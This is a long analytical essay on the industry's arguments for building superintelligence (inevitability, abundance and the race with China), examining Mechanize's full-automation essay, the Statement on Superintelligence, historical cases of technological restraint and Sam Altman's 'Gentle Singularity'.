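# Inevitability, abundance and the race with China: how the AI industry argues for superintelligence

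## What the three messages say and why public choice is at stake

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. They and writers allied with them have given the public three main reasons to accept this: superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides (the inevitability claim), it will make everybody much richer and healthier (the abundance claim), and the United States has to build it before China does (the race claim). Not everyone in the industry makes all three claims, and some of its leaders changed position in 2026, so it matters who made each claim and when.

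Most accounts put a stage called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kind of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The systems of late 2025 could do roughly half of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of humans, which is much harder than outperforming the best individual.

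Companies also use the words loosely. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. But a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. So a company can announce AGI without having built superintelligence, and a listener who confuses the two may think there is nothing left to decide.

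### The three claims

The inevitability claim is that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any particular person, company or government decides. It resembles technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the path of technology, but it doesn't depend on that view. Falling costs might be enough to support it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together these multiply "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. They estimate that even if investment stalled, the computing cost of a fixed AI job would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. If that is right, any ban would have to restrain more people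 every year. But the calculation covers only work that today's models can already do. It doesn't show that the trend leads to superintelligence, and the same researchers think progress may equally hit limits by the end of the decade.

The abundance claim is that superintelligence will make goods, energy, medicine and knowledge plentiful and cheap. In December 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported a version of it from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who predicted that the company's next models would discover new science. Genewein and colleagues describe a more sober version, which they call cognitive industrialization, in which the mental work that AI can do becomes a commodity, cheap and much the same from any supplier. They add that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure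 ageing or repair the climate. They also expect a fair degree of this industrialization even if the best models stop improving. A good part of the promised abundance may therefore not need superintelligence.

The race claim is that the United States and China are competing to build AGI or superintelligence first, and that the United States must win. The usual reason is that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. On this view, a safety measure that delays the United States by a few months may let China gain that advantage instead.

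The three claims are different kinds of statement and fail in different ways. The inevitability claim is a prediction, so evidence about costs, rivals and past attempts to stop a technology bears directly on it. The abundance claim combines a prediction with a value judgement. Someone can believe every forecast of cheap medicine and still think the benefit doesn't justify the risk of losing control of superintelligence. The race claim is a call to build quickly, backed by a warning that China will otherwise take the lead. Someone who fully shares that fear might still prefer a treaty to a race.

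The three messages are more persuasive together than apart. If superintelligence is coming anyway, refusing to build it is futile. If it is good, refusing gives up its benefits, and if a rival will otherwise own it, refusing is dangerous. The economist Albert Hirschman found much the same pattern in 1991 among opponents of reform in general. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises the three objections he identified: a reform will have no real effect on the problem (futility), will make it worse (perversity), or will endanger something else of value, such as economic growth (jeopardy). The inevitability claim is a futility objection. The race claim is close to perversity, since on this view a country that held back for safety's sake would end up less safe. The abundance claim is a jeopardy objection. Such objections are often speculative but sometimes right, so fitting the pattern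 doesn't make the three messages wrong.

Taken literally, though, the claims conflict. If somebody will certainly build superintelligence, a country that refuses to build it doesn't deprive the world of cures, because they will come from somewhere else, perhaps later. And if one side can lose the race, then decisions matter. The claims are consistent in a narrower form, where the world as a whole can't refuse superintelligence but a single country can, and would suffer for it. The argument then depends almost entirely on whether countries could refuse together.

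### When believing a claim helps to make it true

Whether people can refuse superintelligence may depend partly on whether they think they can. A self-fulfilling claim becomes true, or more likely, because people believe it and act on it. The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948), the sociologist who coined that phrase, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others into joining it, and within two days the bank fails. Had nobody believed the rumour, the bank would have survived for years. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

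In another of Merton's examples, which resembles the race claim, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets out the sequence more exactly. People act on a belief, and their actions make it true. They then mistake the outcome for proof that the belief was right from the start. The test is whether a different belief would have led to a different result. In the suspected sequence for superintelligence, investors believe it is inevitable and fund it, engineers join because they think someone will do the work anyway, and legislators see no point in a law that they believe can't succeed. Superintelligence then arrives, and the people who predicted it seem to have been right all along.

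If superintelligence arrived because of decisions people made, the claim that it would arrive whatever anyone decided would still be false.

Showing that this is the real sequence is much harder because, as Biggs warns, a belief that creates a reality looks the same to the people involved as a belief that reflects one. Nor can anyone test what would have happened in the 2020s if investors had been more doubtful. Faith in superintelligence can help companies raise money and recruit staff, but it can't make an algorithm work. Investment bubbles, another of Biggs's examples, show a similar limit, since confidence produces high returns for a while and then the scheme collapses.

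### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most direct challenge to these messages came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably.

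The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, about 65,000 people signed within the month, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatories. The list shows broad support but is little guide to how many people would refuse superintelligence. Measuring that takes a survey, and the institute published one alongside the Statement.

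*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the institute's announcement, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The introduction to the Statement itself sets the bar at "essentially all". The difference affects what the ban would cover, because a system could pass the lower bar years before the higher one. Neither definition includes ordinary AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, places it between two letters from 2023. One, also from the institute, demanded a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The other said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and its signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei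 of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected that nobody could turn the Statement into a policy its signatories would like. He argued that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination would give some global body nearly unchecked power, which he thinks worse. Ball, who was not selling a model, was thus arguing both that a ban would be futile and that it would do harm. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball countered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. That seems right, but it concerns how difficult a ban would be, not whether people may want one. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, disputed the idea of a race, arguing that neither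 country "wins" by building something it cannot control. Harris added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. If so, the two governments can agree on something when both see the danger, but a promise about nuclear command is much narrower than a promise not to build the most valuable technology either side can imagine.

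Experts can judge whether there is scientific consensus, but buy-in has to come from the public, which is why the three claims matter to democratic consent. Consent means something only if people could have said no. People who have concluded that superintelligence is coming regardless may stop objecting, and a government or a company could mistake their resignation for approval. The signatories did not say how to measure buy-in, whether by referendum, legislation or polling. A reader replying to Mowshowitz asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a standard. Probably few have, though it is also rare for developers to publicly rank their own product's risks alongside nuclear war.

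There is a little evidence that people inside the industry have thought about public permission in these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers hearing colleagues say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. This is one person's recollection, posted in support of the Statement, and it doesn't establish company policy, but it suggests that some of the people doing the work thought the public could stop them.

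### Four choices, and what to ask of each claim

"Should we build it?" combines four choices: whether to build superintelligence at all, when, who builds it, and on what terms. A message can close one choice and leave the others open. The inevitability claim removes the choice of whether to build, but usually gives little reason not to debate the terms. The race claim settles who builds it and narrows "when" to "as soon as possible". The abundance claim doesn't strictly close any choice, since people can still say no despite a good reason to say yes, but it implies that every month of delay means lost benefits.

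In September 2026, governments were still disputing who should make decisions about AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI so that safety work can keep up. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

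For any essay or campaign, it helps to ask what its author claims, what evidence supports the claim, who gains if people believe it, and which of the four choices it leaves open. The question about gain is the easiest to misuse, because a financial interest is a reason to check a claim but not to call it false. Altman profits if people believe that AI will discover new science, but it already has. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for a competitor, list as one example OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Critics have interests too. In its report on the Statement, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the news site Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher.

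OpenAI's own position shows how much one can learn by asking the fourth question. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. That reopens, at least on paper, the question of whether to build it. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far the technology may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up, so the timing would depend on safety. The labs would still build it. On the terms, they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

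## Mechanize's argument that full automation cannot be prevented

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, make the fullest explicit argument for inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will eventually do virtually every job that people now do, and that nobody can prevent this. They published the essay on 6 October 2025, about two weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence.

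Mechanize's founders had plenty to gain from engineers who believed their argument. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI developers train and test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and makes benchmarks and grading systems to score them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), it concentrates on software engineering for now, but its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. The essay ends with a hiring notice: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Ten months later, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google had completed the deal by 12 September 2026, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*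 (2026), and Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August.

The essay is about full automation, which needs robots for physical work but only needs AI about as good as a competent worker at each job, whereas superintelligence needs no robots but has to far outdo the best human minds. To extend the argument to superintelligence, you have to add that progress would carry on well past the human level, perhaps because automated researchers would improve AI faster than people can, and that going further would give such an edge that nobody could risk stopping. The second claim is harder to show, because a company gains from an AI worker that does as it is told but gains little from a superintelligence it can't control. Someone could accept everything in the essay about jobs and still think that countries could stop short of superintelligence.

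### The argument step by step

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still gets to the bottom. They don't number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and often several people make them independently.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other end up with much the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
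3. When a technology gives quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely is a technology of this kind, because in the long run it will outcompete AI that only assists them.

Mechanize concludes that full automation will come, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

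This is a strong form of technological determinism, but people also use that name for a separate claim, that technology shapes society. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, gives the example of rice, which needs shared irrigation and so a large group to pay for it and control it, while wheat suits family farms. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on technology's path being fixed, which someone can reject while still believing that technology shapes society. The more technologies shape society, the more it matters which ones people build.

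### Simultaneous discovery

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and using electrolysis. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by more than one person independently. Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model existed only from about 2020.

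These cases show that an invention seldom depends on one inventor. If Whittle had given up, von Ohain's jet would still have flown in 1939. Similarly, if one AI company quits, another will probably get to the same result before long. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, and Bell and Gray were filing at the patent office, which exists to reward inventors. Cases where everybody welcomed the invention can't show what happens when a society would rather not have it. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people could have invented but didn't.

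Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He notes that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Both cases come from a time with far fewer inventors, though. Thousands of researchers in many countries now work on AI, so an obvious next step is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

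Luke Drago, who co-founded a company building AI that answers to individual users, objects in *Technocalvinism* that modern AI depended on unusual decisions. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have earned more. Donors promised a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer, though "decades" is a guess. Maas suggests that other choices may have delayed neural networks by decades, because early funding and attention went to symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. If either estimate is roughly right, people have had a lot of influence over when advanced AI arrives.

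### Convergence between isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, woven cotton, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, which independently evolved much the same camera-like design.

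Mechanize also lists the wheel among the inventions that civilisations developed separately, but Drago has a good counterexample. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts. The Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and moved goods along them without wheels. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts that explanation, because people can push a handcart and the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. Either way, Mesoamericans invented the wheel and didn't adopt it for transport, so invention doesn't guarantee use. If those historians are right, however, the case fits Mechanize's general picture quite well, since a cart gives little advantage without an animal to pull it.

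Ten thousand years is also a strange timescale for a decision about AI, because a comparison this coarse would miss a fifty-year delay in adopting a technology. Drago adds that without a time limit the claim can never be proved false. Someone could cite the cars in Mexico City today as evidence that the wheel eventually arrived there. But the Spanish brought it, which supports a different claim, that societies with stronger technology overpower those without it. The case for inevitability is much stronger when it rests on this kind of competition than on parallel invention.

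### Printing presses, bombs and clones

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed attempts to restrict a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door that the government could use, but the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread across the internet.

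Governments tried to contain presses, machines and encryption that already existed, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, claims that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. On that view, the history of encryption is a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to take back AI models that people have already downloaded. It is a poorer guide to whether governments could stop somebody from training a far more powerful model, at least while training still needs a huge data centre.

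Barnett and colleagues call technologies with unique capabilities the "true test", and nuclear weapons are their main example. Nine countries have the bomb today, but Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them. Some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons as a kind of substitute, and the strongest powers all kept their own. Most countries that considered the bomb therefore gave it up, but the world as a whole still failed to avoid it. That failure is the more worrying precedent for superintelligence, because one system out of control could be enough to harm everyone.

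Barnett and colleagues consider two possible counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They set nuclear power aside because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. They admit that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

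The answer on nuclear power is reasonable, but people can create good substitutes, which make a technology easier to refuse. Drago points to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

The answer on cloning is a larger concession, because a technology now has to offer a quick advantage as well as a unique one before it counts as unstoppable. Drago replies that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, since whether a technology was decisive is judged by whether people built it. That goes a bit far. You can estimate what a technology is worth before you know whether anyone will adopt it, and full automation would be worth a great deal. But if countries held off superintelligence for as long as they have held off cloning, the public would have about a generation to decide about AI, which is a long time.

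### Technologies that people left alone

A better test would look for clearly valuable technologies that people still declined. AI Impacts has tried this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, investigated three of these cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

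Nuclear power is one example of a technology that people have held back. Italy banned it, and safety oversight in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so engineers got less practice and learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. This weakens the comparison with a stream, because water presses harder as it builds up behind a barrier, while holding back a technology can make it less tempting by slowing the learning that would improve it.

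Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates that doing without them lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. But nobody ran a challenge trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, partly because people blame an ethics board for approving a trial that goes wrong but seldom for blocking one that would have saved lives. Russia and China did relax some of their vaccine rules and approved vaccines before the West, though those vaccines were less effective.

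Heninger's remaining case is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The taboo on writing about it was weaker, and after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

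AI Impacts also explains why these cases may not carry over to AI, and its doubts considerably strengthen Mechanize's argument. The biggest is that nobody knows who would have profited from the technologies. Cleaner air or an earlier end to a pandemic benefits everybody, but a power company or a drug company can't charge for most of that benefit. AI companies expect to capture a large share of the value their systems produce, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI on that basis. Inspectors may also struggle to tell a data centre training a new AI from one updating a search engine. Finally, the partial restraint the world has managed with nuclear power still reduces risk, because two plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but the same degree of restraint wouldn't be enough for AI if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world.

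Maas has described a much broader collection of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Other cases fit Mechanize's argument better. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet, but others developed the internet anyway. Japan's shoguns kept a ban on firearms for about 250 years, but in the 1850s American warships forced the country to open its ports.

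Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are soon mostly forgotten, and because people assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes correct. We also can't work out from a list of successes how often restraint succeeds, since nobody knows how many attempts there were. The list only refutes the claim that restraint never works. Maas isn't very hopeful about AI either. In the essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas observes that projects were easier to drop when they were far from completion, their payoff was uncertain and they produced nothing profitable to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled them. AI companies compete with each other and have something to sell at every stage.

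### Competition and whether countries could agree

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room to show why full automation would win. A cleaner with a vacuum still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots that do the whole job and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think virtually every job works like this, so companies that keep people in the process will lose to companies that don't, and any country that refuses AI will quickly fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a fuller case about competition between states, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic once called slowing down untenable.

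This is the most convincing part of the essay. One slow human step can hold up an otherwise automatic process, so removing the last person may be worth more than removing the first.

Drago hopes that AI that helps people work could stay competitive with AI that replaces them. It would have more customers, so its makers would get feedback sooner and improve it faster, as happened with solar panels. Drago admits that nobody can guarantee this. The comparison with solar panels is also weaker than it looks, because they supply the same electricity as a coal plant, while an AI tool that needs a person is a different product from an AI that works alone. Drago also relied on the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, but by August 2026 SiliconANGLE was reporting strong business demand for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

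Drago's argument about talent is stronger. Few people can do the most advanced AI work, so what they choose to build matters. Google's deal with Mechanize comes to more than $40 million for each of Mechanize's 35 or so employees, although part of the money pays for a licence to the company's technology. Google wouldn't pay that much for people it could easily replace. Inventors may well be interchangeable over several decades, as the story of the telephone suggests, but a small number of them seem to matter a lot over the few years in which a government might want to delay AI.

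The larger gap in the essay is about coordination. A country that holds back alone will fall behind, but this wouldn't happen if every country held back. Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to act together as if it were nearly as fixed as the laws of physics, but it could change. Governments have learned to inspect each other's weapons, and AI might help them negotiate agreements and check who is keeping them. Better coordination will come too late if it takes a century and automating the economy takes twenty years. That is a serious reason for pessimism about an agreement, but people can influence how fast both happen.

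### What remains open if the argument is right

Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This doesn't fit well with their statement that the only real choice is to hasten automation or to wait for others to do so. If delay is possible, slowing automation down is a third choice.

Of the four choices, then, the essay's argument rules out only the choice of whether to build. Governments can still delay automation, so the choice of when to build remains open. The choice of who builds is partly open, and engineers face that choice in the hiring notice. Regulation sets the terms, which could include who owns the machines and who receives the income from them.

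To argue against delay, Barnett and colleagues have to show that automation is good and that sooner is better. They spend two paragraphs on this near the end, promising great material abundance, cures that could extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. As *Water Above the Ocean* complains, they offer no evidence for any of it. Barnett has also made less cheerful forecasts. Drago recalls that earlier in 2025 Barnett guessed there was about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people will have other income, and that governments already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that the rulers of many oil-rich countries neglect their people because they don't depend on the people's work. Either way, people's lives would depend on the terms on which they received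 this income, and a delay would give governments more time to settle those terms.

That partly sympathetic reply also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The reply adds that not all water runs to the sea, since some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Its author accepts that delay causes deaths, expects attempts to block self-driving cars to kill people, and doesn't want the United States to stop on its own, but still holds people who speed up automation responsible for leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

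Drago also thinks that Mechanize's view excuses engineers from responsibility for what they build. The word "technocalvinism" refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago finds it odd that believers in destiny recruit so hard, as Calvin did by preaching, Marx by writing a pamphlet to start the revolution that history was supposed to guarantee, and Mechanize by advertising for staff. People can hurry along something that would have happened anyway, so this isn't quite a contradiction. But if engineers can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it a little by staying away. Barnett and colleagues can't easily hold both that this choice matters enough to advertise for staff and that the future will be roughly the same whatever anyone chooses now.

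### Different theories of history

Most of this argument is about how to interpret history, and very little is about how AI works. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) found the same in older disputes about AI, some months before the Mechanize essay appeared. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, compare "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, with "skeptics", who don't. The strongest transformationalists think the change is certain, and weaker ones think it is likely. To take either side, a person has to answer three questions that Fisher and Severini think science can't settle. Can a machine be intelligent, and how would anyone know? How much history should people use to predict technology? Will progress keep accelerating, hold steady or slow down?

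Their examples show how much the answer depends on the pattern a person expects to find. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the whole history of technology. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten out. Modis also once expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, which can't be determined from past data.

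Some of the doubts that Fisher and Severini report now look weaker. One was that an AI that learns from human behaviour might only replicate it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proof about fluid flow. Better AI systems make it more likely that machines can do all the work, and they strengthen Mechanize's point about competitive advantage, but they don't show whether governments could agree to stop.

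Fisher and Severini trace the argument from competition back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who argued in 1993 that superintelligence would bring such large gains that people would do anything to build it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it was. That would make Mechanize's claim partly self-fulfilling. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. But Fisher and Severini don't measure how much of the race comes from belief in inevitability and how much from hope of profit. A company that expects to make a fortune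 from AI would have good reason to build it even if it thought others could be stopped.

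## Sam Altman's promise of abundance in "The Gentle Singularity"

Mechanize's founders argue mainly that nobody can prevent automation, and say little about why anyone would want it. Sam Altman does roughly the opposite in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post that takes superintelligence almost for granted and concentrates on how rich it will make people and how normal it will feel. "Singularity" is an older term for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and technology starts to advance too fast for anyone to predict. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, expected a sharp break with the past, whereas Altman thinks the change will be gradual.

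### Superintelligence as something already happening

Altman begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the metaphor implies that people can't turn back, though Altman hasn't yet given a reason why. Altman adds that the least likely part of the work is over, and ends by hoping that we scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

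Altman had already called the AI revolution "unstoppable" in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean around the early 2030s. His reason was that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, works and improves predictably as companies put more resources into it. That is good evidence that somebody can build very powerful AI, but weak evidence that people couldn't decide against it. Altman even wrote, in a passage that Siegler quotes, that the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will". It therefore depends on people wanting to continue and on governments approving power stations.

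Altman also makes the change sound easy to live with. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that people did all of this in 1000 BCE too, so Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive. Altman adds that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. He is right about the mathematics, because a curve that doubles at a steady rate has the same shape at every point. But how gentle the singularity is depends on how long each doubling takes. An economy that doubles every year and one that doubles every century both follow such a curve, and laws and careers could only keep up with the second.

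James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please, is more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he points out that important technologies have usually taken a while to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. A similar delay with AI would give people time to adjust, but it would also delay the riches. Altman suggests that we might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, and it's hard to see how change that fast could be so manageable.

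Pethokoukis also reads the essay as well-timed persuasion, an answer to Dario Amodei's warnings about unemployment and to polls showing a doubtful public. Pethokoukis argues that "resistance dissolves" if the future feels inevitable and not threatening.

Others have been ruder. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) traced this kind of vision to science fiction, such as Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which technology has freed everyone from material want. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likened many of Altman's statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel and summed up the 2025 essay as a claim that AI is all upside. That summary isn't quite fair, since Altman does write that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that there are "serious challenges". But he follows almost every admission with a reassurance. He says that the world will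 be getting richer as those jobs disappear, and that society will adapt quickly even though it will make mistakes.

### How cheap intelligence would make other things cheap

Altman's economic argument starts with research, where AI already helps people build better AI. If it lets researchers do ten years of work in a year, or in a month, AI will improve much faster. Altman calls this a "larval" form of self-improvement, because AI systems don't yet rewrite their own code without people. The economic value that AI creates also draws investment into more data centres, which run more AI.

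Robots extend the same process to the physical world. Manufacturers would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip factories and data centres. Once machines build the hardware that AI runs on, hardly anyone needs to be paid at any stage, and the main remaining cost is power. Altman therefore expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

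The electricity for a ChatGPT query costs very little. Altman says the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, and Mowshowitz notes that this is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent would power nearly 200 queries. An agent that works for hours uses far more electricity, but that would still cost much less than a person's wages.

Altman explained in 2021 how this would make other things cheap. Labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain. If robots use solar power to build a house from materials other robots mined nearby, the house costs little more than renting the robots, and that rent also falls when robots make the robots. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years.

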